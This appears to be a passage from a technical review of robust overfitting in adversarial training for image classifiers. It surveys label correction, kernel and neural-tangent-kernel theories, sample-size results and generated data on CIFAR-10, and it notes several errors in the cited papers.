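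These runs used a constant learning rate and no weight decay. When the learning rate dropped suddenly, as in the main experiment of Rice and colleagues, the second fall did not appear within 1,000 epochs. Dong and colleagues suggest that the very low learning rate delays it.

### Corrected labels

If wrong labels cause the overfitting, better labels should reduce it. Dong and colleagues train one network adversarially and use its predictions to label the attacked images for a second network of the same design. They divide the first network's scores by a constant (the temperature) before converting them to probabilities, then take a weighted average of the result and the original label. On CIFAR-10, the temperature was 1.47 and the predictions had a weight of 80%. They set both values automatically to best fit the labels of attacked validation images.

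The table compares training on the original labels with training on labels mixed with predictions, using either fixed settings from earlier work or automatic settings. All networks are 18-layer ResNets trained with a radius of 8/255, and the figures are robust error under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Dataset | Labels | Best | Final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 52.65 | 58.58 | 5.93 |
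| CIFAR-10 | Fixed settings | 51.24 | 53.67 | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Automatic settings | 50.95 | 51.20 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 75.21 | 80.25 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed settings | 74.23 | 76.42 | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Automatic settings | 73.64 | 73.76 | 0.12 |

Corrected labels nearly removed the rise on both datasets and improved the best checkpoint. For a larger Wide ResNet, the rise on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.25 points to 0.46. The ResNet-18's final standard error on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher with automatic settings (15.5%) than with original labels (15.1%).

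Softer labels discourage overconfident predictions even when the labels are no more accurate, so the improvement alone does not prove that the original labels were wrong. The comparison with fixed settings is stronger evidence, because both methods soften the labels, but the settings that best fitted the validation labels also best prevented overfitting.

### Overfitted networks that stay robust

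Fitting noisy labels under attack need not ruin a deep network's robustness either. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that infinitely many networks can fit every attacked training point almost perfectly and still have low robust test error. The networks they construct match the best possible classifier except in a small cube around each mislabelled training point, where they output that point's incorrect label.

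For an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, each cube must extend at least ε from its training point in every coordinate. A new point is misclassified if it falls inside a cube, but an attacker can also move points into the cube from up to 2ε away from the training point. The region vulnerable to attack therefore has up to 2^d times the volume of the cube, so memorised noise raises robust error more than standard error. Both errors can still be small if the cubes occupy little of the space where data occur.

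The proof requires classes at least 2ε apart, true label probabilities that stay away from 50%, and a radius below one sixth of the smallest distance between training points. The first condition is plausible for CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues cite a distance of at least 0.21 between images of different classes, and the usual radius is 8/255, or about 0.03. If the true label probabilities vary smoothly enough, the network needs only slightly more parameters than there are training points.

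However, building such a network requires knowing the best possible classifier, which is what training is supposed to find. The adversarial loss cannot distinguish these networks from others that fit the attacked training points equally well but can behave badly everywhere else. The network that training reaches depends on the optimiser, starting weights and learning rate. Shi and colleagues leave open how an algorithm could find a good one.

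## Kernel regression with augmented and adversarial points

Shi and colleagues' construction shows that many functions can fit the same attacked training points and still differ everywhere else. Kernel regression is simple enough that we can work out which of these functions training selects. Zhang and Li use it to compare noise augmentation with adversarial training, and find that both methods favour functions that are flat at the training points and steep between them when the penalty is too weak.

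### Linear regression on nonlinear features

Kernel regression is linear regression on transformed inputs. For a single number x, the features might be x and x², so the model is f(x) = w₁x + w₂x². It is curved in x but linear in its weights. The kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the features of two inputs, here xx′ + x²x′². The ordinary fitted function is always a weighted sum of the kernels K(xᵢ, x) at the n training points, so fitting it requires only n coefficients, even with infinitely many features. Kernel ridge regression minimises

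(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

where ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector.

A very wide neural network behaves almost like such a model, because its parameters hardly move during training and its output is nearly linear in them over that small range. The output's derivatives with respect to the parameters act as fixed features, and their kernel is the neural tangent kernel. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that this kernel stays constant during training as the width goes to infinity.

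### The small-radius limit

A small perturbation δ changes the prediction by about ∇f(xᵢ)·δ, where ∇f(xᵢ) is the slope of the function at the training point. The calculation is then the same as in linear regression, with this local slope in place of w. For an ℓ2 attack, adversarial training minimises approximately

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂)² + λ‖f‖²

With noise of length ε in a random direction, the first term becomes the average of rᵢ² + (ε²/d)‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

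If the model has enough features to fit the data, the residuals tend to zero as ε and λ shrink. Dividing what remains by ε² shows that adversarial training chooses, among the interpolators, the one that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂² + (λ/ε²)‖f‖²

Noise augmentation minimises the same expression with λ/ε² multiplied by d. The ratio of λ to ε² therefore determines the fit:

- If λ is much larger than ε², though still small, the norm dominates and training returns the standard minimum-norm interpolator.
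- If λ is much smaller than ε², the slopes dominate and training flattens the function at every training point as far as the features allow.
- If λ and ε² are comparable, the fit lies between these two.

To find the direction of the correction, write f = f₀ + h, where f₀ is the standard fit and h is zero at every training point. The squared norms of f₀ and h add, so the norm term favours h = 0, while the slope term favours an h whose slopes cancel those of f₀. The correction is therefore subtracted. (One formula in the preprint adds it, and one list swaps the first two regimes, but a lemma and a later discussion there agree with the objective above.)

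Suppose the only training point is x = 1 with target 1, and the features are x and x². The interpolators are (1 − b)x + bx², with slope 1 + b at the training point. Minimising the objective gives b = (λ/ε² − 1)/(2λ/ε² + 1). The table assumes that the true function is f(x) = x and that new inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| λ/ε² | Fitted function | Slope at the training point | Steepest slope | Standard risk |
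|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.5x + 0.5x² | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.75x − 0.75x² | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 2x − x² | 0 | 4 | 0.53 |

Moderate flattening improves on the standard fit, and here it happens to recover the true function exactly. Complete flattening makes the fitted function almost three times as steep as the standard fit at its steepest point and quadruples the standard risk.

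With a linear kernel, f(x) = w·x has the same slope w everywhere. The objective becomes (1 + λ/ε²)‖w‖₂², which the minimum-norm interpolator minimises for every value of λ/ε², so the correction is zero. This form of overfitting therefore occurs only with nonlinear features.

It also needs an attack on the inputs. In the kernel method of Ribeiro and colleagues, the attacker instead perturbs the features, which adds ε‖f‖ to every absolute residual. A function that is flat only at the training points still incurs this penalty. In their experiments, the untuned method adapted to the target function much as cross-validated kernel ridge regression does.

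### Two nearby training points

Zhang and Li explain the steepness between training points using an example with two nearby points. The coordinate t measures position along the line through them, with the points at t = −1 and t = 1 and their targets equal to −1 and 1, respectively. The true function is f(t) = t.

A function that fits both points and is flat at both must satisfy four conditions. When the points are close, higher powers of t would require very large weights, so the fit is approximately the cubic

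f(t) = (3t − t³)/2

The curve still has to rise by 2 between the points, but its slope is zero at both, so somewhere in between it must be steeper than the line. At the midpoint its slope is 1.5. Its standard risk between the points is 2/105, or about 0.019 (the preprint gives 8/105), compared with zero for the line.

Under an attack of radius 0.1, the robust squared error on the two training points is about 0.0002 for the cubic and 0.01 for the line. On new points spread evenly between them, it is about 0.05 for the cubic and still 0.01 for the line. The cubic therefore has a lower robust training error but a higher robust test error than the line, even though the data contain no noise.

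The standard fit usually bends slightly because the quadratic feature also receives some weight. If this adds a term q(t² − 1), the slopes at the two points are 1 + 2q and 1 − 2q, with mean square 1 + 4q². A penalty on the slopes therefore removes the bend first. Flattening the fit at the two points also requires the cubic feature, which varies much less over a short interval and so needs a much larger weight.

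If the points are a distance 2r apart, the bend disappears once λ/ε² falls well below about r², but the ends become flat only once it falls well below about r⁴. Between these values, roughly 0.0001 to 0.01 for r = 0.1, the fit is close to the true line. Zhang and Li prove that, for two points close enough together, some λ of order ε² gives both a lower standard risk and a lower maximum slope than the standard fit, while a much smaller λ makes both higher.

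Zhang and Li's limiting formula for adversarial training is accurate when the penalty λ is well above ε^2.5 and well below ε. For smaller penalties, it determines only the part of the function that affects values and slopes at the training points. They conjecture that as λ falls below ε⁴, ε⁶ and so on, training also flattens higher derivatives. In the two-point example, also removing the curvature at both ends would raise the slope at the midpoint from 1.5 to 1.875.

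### A quadratic kernel in many dimensions

Zhang and Li prove a similar result for the kernel K(x, x′) = a₁²x·x′ + a₂²(x·x′)² when the true function is linear and each of the n training points lies one unit along a different coordinate axis. If all the targets are 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1, the flattened fit is 2s − s², where s is the sum of the input's coordinates. This is the many-dimensional version of 2x − x² in the table. For n = 100, its steepest slope within distance 1 of the origin is 220, compared with 6 for the standard fit and 10 for the true function.

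According to the theorem, when the targets are random and n is large, too weak a penalty more than doubles the steepest slope with probability above 99.99%. Such a penalty also raises the standard risk, while a suitable λ of order ε² lowers it. The printed inequalities swap the middle and larger penalties, but the ranking in the text matches the two-point case.

The effect depends on the average target. Between any two points, a quadratic function changes by the distance times the average of its slopes at the two ends, so it cannot fit two different targets and be flat at both points. Flattening can therefore act only on the part the targets share, which is their mean. If the mean is not zero, the ratio of the steepest slopes grows in proportion to √n.

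For more general kernels, Zhang and Li prove that too weak a penalty makes the fitted function steeper than the standard fit when there are many noise-free training points. They do not prove in general that a suitable penalty improves on the standard fit, and rely on simulations instead.

### Simulations and MNIST digits

Both simulations used inputs of length 1 and the target x₁ + x₂². One had 50 training points in three dimensions and a Gaussian kernel, which gives nearby points similar predictions. The other had 150 points in 20 dimensions and a quadratic kernel. Zhang and Li made 40 noisy copies of each point. As the penalty λ increased from zero, the standard test error and the steepest slope both fell until λ was near ε², then rose. At the smallest penalties, the augmented fit was worse than the standard one, as predicted.

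For adversarial training, Zhang and Li ran gradient descent without a penalty on the three-dimensional problem. At each step, the attacker chose the worst of 40 random directions. Standard test error fell from 0.238 after 10 iterations to 0.136 after 1,000, then rose to 0.151 after 30,000. The steepest slope also rose late in training. Its recorded values, around 0.03, are too small for a function that fits these targets, so only the trend is informative. They did not measure robust error directly.

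The MNIST results fit the theory less well. For each pair of digits, Zhang and Li trained on 100 images labelled 1 or −1, with 40 noisy copies of each, and tested on 2,000. The table gives the mean squared test error. The standard fit's error hardly changed over this range of penalties.

| Digits | Augmented, λ = 10⁻¹⁴ | Augmented, best λ | Augmented, λ = 10⁻⁷ | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 0.1615 | 0.1603 | 0.2148 | 0.2149 |
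| 3 and 4 | 0.0968 | 0.0965 | 0.1493 | 0.1494 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.0685 | 0.0607 | 0.0887 | 0.0888 |

At large penalties, the augmented fit matches the standard one, as the formula predicts. At very small penalties, it is clearly better for all three pairs, although it should be worse. For 2 and 7, augmentation also lowers the steepest slope from 5.8 to 3.3. Error rises noticeably only for 1 and 6 when the penalty falls below its best value.

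Zhang and Li suspect that very small singular values in the matrices caused numerical problems. Another possible explanation is that the noisy copies did not fully flatten the fitted function, since 40 copies can constrain its slope in at most 40 directions and an MNIST image has 784. Both simulations that agreed with the theory used more copies than dimensions.

### Training time in very wide networks

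Zhang and Li use a shrinking penalty as a proxy for training time, whereas Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, analyse adversarial training directly. They limit the duration of gradient ascent on the input rather than the attack's radius. For the linearised network, they fix the output's gradient with respect to the input at its initial value. The attack then multiplies the residual at training point i by a factor mᵢ, which depends on that gradient and the attack's strength.

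For squared loss, the prediction at time t, averaged over random starting weights, is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − exp(−KΞ)) y

Here K contains the kernel values between training points, k(x) contains those between x and the training points, and y contains the targets. Ξ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the factors mᵢ added up over training time. Ordinary training has the same formula with every diagonal entry of Ξ equal to t.

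In this model, adversarial training changes only how fast the network learns from each point. If every mᵢ were 3, the network would follow the ordinary path three times as fast. With unequal factors it follows a different path, but for small enough attacks the exponential still tends to zero. The network therefore ends at the interpolator that ordinary training would reach, and loses the robustness it gained on the way. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting. Early stopping helps because it ends training on the more robust part of the path.

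The endpoints differ because the theories treat a perfectly fitted point differently. In Fu and Wang's linearised model, the attack multiplies the residual, so it has no effect once the residual is zero. The updates also use the features of the original inputs instead of the attacked ones. Zhang and Li's attack adds ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂ to the residual, so training continues to flatten the function after it fits the data.

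The table compares what each theory implies for late training with the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues.

| Late in training | Zhang and Li, weak penalty | Fu and Wang | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training error | Falls | Rises under a real attack | Falls |
| Robust test error | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Standard test error | Rises | Moves towards that of ordinary training | Falls slightly |

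Degeneration to the ordinary fit would explain the fall in standard error, since ordinary networks are more accurate on unperturbed images. But it would make the network easy to attack even on its training images, and robust training error kept falling. The CIFAR-10 network's robust test error also stayed far below that of an ordinarily trained network. The flattening account correctly predicts the fall in robust training error, but it predicts a rise in standard error, which occurred on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

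Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) had already proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training of very wide networks can reach almost zero robust training loss. This result supports the flattening account's claim of low robust training error but does not cover test error.

### Learning speeds as parameters

Fu and Wang also turned their formula into a training method, Adv-NTK, which adjusts the diagonal entries of Ξ to minimise the loss on attacked validation images. They used 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2,000 of them for validation. The table gives robust test error in percent at a radius of 8/255.

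| Network | Finite width, adversarial training, final | Infinite width, ordinary training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 73.1 | 97.2 | 76.6 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 79.0 | 95.3 | 78.1 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 87.4 | 98.7 | 73.2 |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 88.9 | 98.4 | 76.5 |

Changing the learning speeds alone makes the infinitely wide networks much more robust, which gives this part of the theory some support. The comparison with finite networks is less convincing, because several of the deeper finite networks ended at 90% error, no better than guessing, and Adv-NTK did not beat the best checkpoints from adversarial training. Fu and Wang suggest that finite networks gain extra robustness from nonlinear effects that their theory leaves out.

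### Early stopping without adversarial training

Recent work on wide networks also finds that stopping early protects robustness when the targets are noisy, even if training uses no attacks. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study regression on true functions with smoothness s, which roughly counts how many derivatives they have. They prove that an early-stopped network attains the best possible rate for robust risk,

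ε^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

More data reduces the second term but not the first, which arises because the true function can change within the attack radius. If training continues until the network fits the noise, the robust risk instead grows without limit. For an interpolator built from a kernel with a narrow spike at each training point, the standard risk tends to zero as the sample grows, but the robust risk becomes infinite after a finite training time.

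Interpolators are vulnerable because an attacker can move a new input onto a nearby training point where the model has fitted the noise. The lower bound in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* therefore contains the largest squared noise among the training points within the attack radius. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, the largest absolute noise value is typically about 1.8 with 10 such points and 3.4 with 1,000. More data can therefore make an interpolator less robust, which the paper calls a curse of sample size.

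Standard error need not follow the same pattern. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) calculates the standard test error of kernel gradient descent on a noisy classification task. The error is lowest either at a finite time or at interpolation, depending on the balance between the kernel's linear part, which learns the true relation, and its higher-order parts, which fit the noise. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments with randomly labelled images, shallow models got worse late in training, but larger and deeper convolutional networks hardly needed early stopping.

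### Kernels that change during training

The wide-network theories assume a fixed kernel, but a finite network's kernel changes during training. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) reports that the kernel passes through three stages during adversarial training but does not establish why. Fu and Wang cite 2022 experiments by Noel Loo and colleagues in which the kernel quickly came to encode robust features. A network whose kernel has changed this way would not return to the ordinary fit, because its final interpolator would use different features.

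Even with a fixed kernel, adversarial training on the inputs is hard to solve exactly. When the attacker can move each input, the solution may no longer be a finite sum of kernels at the training points. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) calls the training problem open and, like Zhang and Li, linearises the loss for small radii.

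## More data: sample size in Gaussian models and generated images on CIFAR-10

An interpolator trained on noisy targets can become less robust as its sample grows. On CIFAR-10, however, extra images lowered the best robust error more than any other remedy Rice and colleagues tried. Linear models can explain why robustness requires so much data. In the linear setting, more data can also raise an adversarially trained model's standard error, and adversarial training on a small sample can leave a model easier to attack than ordinary training does.

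### One sample for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes centred at μ and −μ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The centre μ has length √d, so its d coordinates have a typical size of 1. The classifier's weights are the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

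Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of μ is 1 and σ = 5. With a single training point, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 5, so 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. But the errors in the weights mostly cancel when the classifier adds up the coordinates. On new inputs, its score for the correct class averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, which gives an error rate of 0.004%.

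Under an ℓ∞ attack they do not cancel, because the attacker pushes every coordinate against the sign of its weight. The weights have a mean absolute value of 4.07, so an attack of radius 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 × 4.07 × 10,000, or about 20,000. That is twice the average score, so the robust error is close to 100%. If the weights were exactly μ, the same attack would lower the score by only 5,000, which would leave the average ten standard deviations above zero. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, but one training point is not enough to find it.

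With n training points, the noise in each weight has standard deviation σ/√n. When this noise dominates the weights, the attack lowers the score by about 0.8εσd/√n, while the average score stays at d. Robustness therefore requires n to be at least of order ε²σ². One training point gives good standard accuracy as long as the noise in the score, which is of order σ²√d, is small compared with d. σ² can therefore be as large as a small multiple of √d, and at that noise level robustness requires on the order of ε²√d points.

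In the table, σ is half the fourth root of d, so σ = 5 at d = 10,000, and the radius is 0.5.

| Dimensions | Training points for standard error below 1% | Training points for robust error below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 60 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | about 510 |

The first hundredfold increase in dimension multiplies the number of points by 6 and the second by 8.5, approaching the factor of 10 that square-root growth would give.

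Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other learning algorithm can do much better. They draw the coordinates of μ from a standard normal distribution. After n training points, the best estimate of μ has coordinates of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is much less than σ². The attacker subtracts this estimate from every input in the positive class and adds it to every input in the negative class. The two classes then have identical distributions given the training data, so no classifier learned from that data can have expected error below 50%.

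This attack is possible as long as no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε. The largest of d normal coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical size, so the attack works for n up to order ε²√d / log d. The lower bound therefore differs from the upper bound only by a factor of log d. The attacker needs the training data but not the trained model, and the same two perturbations work against every model.

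Limited data can therefore produce a gap between robust and standard accuracy even when the true classifier has none. It also produces a robust generalisation gap. The classifier trained on one point easily resists the attack on that point, where its score is about 260,000, but fails on new points. The theorem does not explain robust overfitting, however, because it applies to every algorithm, including one that stops training at the best moment. It limits how robust the best checkpoint can be, but does not establish whether training past that checkpoint reduces robustness.

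Some of the evidence that first motivated the theorem probably reflected robust overfitting. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the attacked training images. Its robust test accuracy was 47%, about 50 points below its training accuracy, and they suggested the dataset might be too small. Rice and colleagues later recovered about 8 points without new data by stopping a similar run early.

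Their experiments with smaller training sets are more direct evidence. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a given robust accuracy required many more training images than the same standard accuracy. SVHN has over 600,000 training images, enough to see standard accuracy level off well before robust accuracy did.

### When a nonlinear step removes the cost

The √d sample requirement for robust learning does not hold for all high-dimensional data. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second problem where every coordinate is either 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need on the order of √d training points, up to a logarithmic factor, at the radii where they can be robust at all. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any ℓ∞ attack of radius below 1, so one training point is enough for robust accuracy too.

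MNIST resembles this problem because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a fixed thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed for robustness. A similar layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values. Linear models can therefore overstate the amount of data needed for robustness when the data have a structure that a nonlinear model can use.

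### When more data raises the standard loss

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, ask how the standard loss of an adversarially trained classifier changes as its training set grows. They use the same two Gaussian classes and ℓ∞ attacks, with a linear loss, −y w·x, and weights limited to the range from −W to W. They report three regimes:

- With a weak attack, more data always lowers the standard loss.
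- With a medium attack, somewhat weaker than the class means, the loss falls, rises and then falls again.
- With an attack at least as strong as the class means, the loss eventually rises with every added point.

The linear loss makes the mechanism easy to follow. Let uⱼ be the average of coordinate j over the training set, after multiplying each input by its label. Adversarial training then chooses each weight separately to maximise

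wⱼuⱼ − ε|wⱼ|

The best weight is W if uⱼ is above ε and −W if uⱼ is below −ε. In between, the best weight is zero, because with any other weight the attack subtracts more than the coordinate adds.

In a small sample, uⱼ varies widely and often exceeds ε by chance, usually in the correct direction. As the sample grows, uⱼ converges to the true mean, so the weight ends at zero if that mean is smaller than ε. The table shows expected losses for a single coordinate with mean 1, noise of standard deviation 2, W = 1 and ε = 1.5. Lower is better, and a weight of zero gives a loss of zero.

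| Training points | Standard loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| 2 | −0.32 | 0.28 |
| 10 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

More data worsens only the standard loss, the only loss Min and colleagues study. The robust loss improves throughout, because the model learns to rely less on the coordinate, which this attack can overturn. Javanmard and colleagues found the same tradeoff with unlimited data, and small samples hide it. In robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, robust performance gets worse while standard performance improves.

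The medium regime depends on an error in the derivation. Min and colleagues take the trained weight to be W × sign(u − ε sign(u)), which gives −W instead of zero when u lies between 0 and ε. For u = 0.5, ε = 0.9 and W = 1, the training loss under attack is 1.4 with a weight of −1 and 0 with a weight of zero. The next table compares the expected standard loss under their formula with that of the true minimiser, for the same coordinate and ε = 0.9.

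| Training points | Published formula | True minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| 20 | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| 100 | −0.38 | −0.69 |

With the correct weights, the intermediate rise disappears and the linear loss has two regimes instead of three. More data always lowers the standard loss when ε is below the mean, and eventually raises it when ε is above the mean.

Other losses may still have a middle regime. Min and colleagues simulate one-dimensional Gaussian data with a class mean of 1 and a loss that counts mistakes. For radii between 0.7 and 1.0, they find that the loss rises and then falls as the training set grows. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises points on the wrong side of its margin, more data raised the standard loss at a radius of 0.7, although both class means were 1.

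They also prove that more training data can increase standard error when the attack is strong and the loss counts mistakes. Their example has N columns, each with one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ, and the classifier sets a separate boundary height in each column. Without any data, the boundary is at zero and classifies every point correctly. If the attack radius exceeds 2μ, making a training point robust pushes the boundary past the other point in its column, so half the points in every column with training data are misclassified. With ten columns, the expected standard error is 5% after one training point and 33% after ten, and it approaches 50% as the training set grows. No classifier could resist this attack, because it can move either point in a column past the other.

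In one-dimensional linear regression, more data begins to hurt at a radius between 0.6 and 0.8 for standard normal inputs, and between 4 and 7 for inputs equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5. Min and colleagues suggest that the Poisson data is more robust because its inputs are whole numbers and cannot be packed closely together. Scale alone could explain the difference. The Poisson inputs have a root mean square of 6.4, and dividing the range from 4 to 7 by this value gives 0.6 to 1.1.

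The CIFAR-10 attacks that Raghunathan and colleagues used seem to be in the weak regime, since training against them lowered standard accuracy by less when there were more images.

### Adversarial training on too few samples

In the examples above, adversarial training made the model more robust. But Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that it can make a classifier less robust than ordinary training would, even when the labels are correct and training and testing use the same attack.

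In their model, the first coordinate is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining coordinates are standard normal noise. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the true label never changes. There are fewer training points than noise coordinates, so a classifier can separate the training set using noise alone.

Let κ be the largest margin that the noise coordinates can achieve by themselves on the training set, which is roughly √(d/n) when d is much larger than n. During adversarial training, the attack reduces the first coordinate's contribution from r/2 to r/2 − ε and leaves the noise coordinates untouched. The robust max-margin classifier divides its weight between the first coordinate and the best direction in the noise in the ratio

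(r/2 − ε) : κ

A stronger training attack makes the classifier rely more on noise it has memorised. The table uses r = 12, 1,000 dimensions and 50 training points, as in one of the paper's simulations, with κ ≈ 4.35 and a test attack of radius 4.5.

| Training radius | Weight on the first coordinate, relative to the noise | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1.38 | below 0.01% | 1.9% |
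| 3 | 0.69 | below 0.01% | 15% |
| 4.5 | 0.34 | 1.9% | 30% |

Clarysse and colleagues prove that the robust error rises steadily with the training radius, whatever the strength of the test attack, as long as the attack leaves labels unchanged. The result also holds for small ℓ1 attacks, because the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the first coordinate. An ℓ∞ attack would affect the noise coordinates too, and adversarial training would then reduce the classifier's use of them.

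The harm at first grows with the number of dimensions per training point, but it shrinks when data become even scarcer, because ordinary training then also fails to find the useful coordinate.

Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in images, using attacks that target the object itself. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, the attacker could black out a two-by-two-pixel square. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with artificially chosen backgrounds, the attacker could blur the bird or change its brightness. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small samples and a lower one on large samples. For the brightness attack, the two errors crossed at around 200 images.

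With 20 Waterbirds images, adversarial training slightly reduced how often an attack changed the network's prediction, but it raised the standard error by more. Ordinary training did not always fail on samples this small. In the version published in 2023, Clarysse and colleagues report that its standard error was below 10% at the smallest sample size in one comparison.

The harm remained with early stopping and with the learning rate and weight decay tuned to minimise robust error on held-out images, so it differs from robust overfitting. The harm also depends on the attack. Most CIFAR-10 experiments let the attacker change every pixel slightly. Adversarial training on 50,000 images greatly improves robustness to those attacks.

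### Generated data in linear regression

If robustness needs more data than accuracy does, a natural remedy is to manufacture some. Xing (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, analyses a two-stage method that resembles robust self-training:

1. Fit ordinary ridge regression with penalty λ to n labelled points, which gives weights w₀.
2. Draw an unlimited number of new inputs, give each the pseudo-label w₀·x plus random noise, and train a second model adversarially on these points alone.

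The inputs are standard normal, and the true weights w* have a fixed length, which the calculations below set to 1. The noise added to the pseudo-labels has the same variance σ² as the noise in the real targets. The attack is ℓ2.

In the second stage, the model has unlimited data from a linear problem whose true weights are w₀. Javanmard and colleagues' result for unlimited data therefore applies with w₀ in place of w*, and the final weights are

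w = w₀ / (1 + α)

Here α is the penalty from their formula for the best weights under attack, calculated for w₀. The second stage shortens the weights but cannot correct their direction, so any noise the first model fitted stays in the result.

To calculate the risk, let p again be the amount by which the ridge fit's component along w* falls short of 1, and p′ the rate at which p grows with λ. In the proportional regime, the squared length of w₀ tends to

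L² = 1 − p + (γσ² − λ)p′

The standard risk of the final model is then

S = σ² + 1 − 2(1 − p)/(1 + α) + L²/(1 + α)²

Its robust risk follows from Javanmard and colleagues' formula, with ‖w‖₂ = L/(1 + α). (Xing leaves out the constant σ² in the first term of that formula.)

The next table continues the earlier example with unit noise, ε = 0.5 and two labelled points per dimension.

| Method | Standard risk | Robust risk |
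|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the labelled points | 2.00 | 4.10 |
| Adversarial training on the labelled points | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| Two stages, no ridge penalty | 1.54 | 2.64 |
| Two stages, λ = 0.7 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| Ridge regression alone, λ = 5 | 1.73 | 1.97 |
| Adversarial training with unlimited labelled data | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Without a ridge penalty, the two-stage method does worse here than adversarial training on the labelled points. With half a labelled point per dimension (γ = 2), its robust risk is much lower, at 2.87 compared with 4.20. In Xing's simulations, the two-stage method also overtakes plain adversarial training as the number of dimensions per labelled point grows.

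The second stage does better because every generated point is new. The model cannot shrink its residuals by overfitting, so the pull on the weights stays strong. At γ = 2, the pull is 0.86, compared with 0.26 for adversarial training on the labelled points.

The ridge penalty reduces the noise in w₀ that reaches the final model through the pseudo-labels. Without it, the two-stage method shows double descent, as ordinary and adversarial training do. The best penalty for making pseudo-labels differs from the one that makes the first model predict best. In the table's example, λ = 0.5 gives the first model its lowest standard risk, but about 0.7 gives the final model its lowest robust risk. The best penalty also depends on the attack. In simulations with 50 labelled points, 200 dimensions and little noise, Xing finds that the best λ is close to zero without an attack, about 1 at ε = 0.3 and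 about 3 at ε = 0.5.

To choose λ, Xing derives a fast approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each labelled point after fitting it to the others. The approximation directly estimates the final model's robust risk. Choosing λ this way gives a robust risk of 1.03 at ε = 0.7, compared with 1.11 when λ is tuned for the first model's standard risk. At ε = 0.3, the two methods give almost the same result. A model that always predicts zero would have a risk of about 1, so neither method improves on it at ε = 0.7.

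In the table, ridge regression does nearly as well as the two-stage method without an attack or any generated data. The inputs here vary equally in all directions, so knowing their distribution does not help find the direction of w*, and the second stage only shrinks the estimate further. They lack the covariance information that made robust self-training work in the noise-free problem. Generated inputs would help more if the variances were unequal, because adversarial training could then shrink the estimate along the directions that matter least for prediction.

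*Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis to two-layer neural networks. The first stage again has about as many dimensions as labelled points, and the second has far more points than dimensions. In each stage, the network predicts about as well as a linear model with a ridge penalty specific to that stage, so the comparison with a ridge penalty holds for at least some networks that are nonlinear in their inputs. The result covers attacks of moderate strength, whereas most earlier theory on adversarial training of such networks let the attack shrink to zero.

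### Augmented and generated images on CIFAR-10

Networks have gained far more from generated data than we would expect from this linear model. The table gives peak robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 from four studies, measured with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

| Year | Study | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues | Augmentation with weight averaging | about 60% |
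| 2021 | Sven Gowal and colleagues | Generated images | about 66% |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | Images from better diffusion models | about 71% |
| 2024 | Brian Bartoldson and colleagues | Compute-efficient scaling | about 74% |

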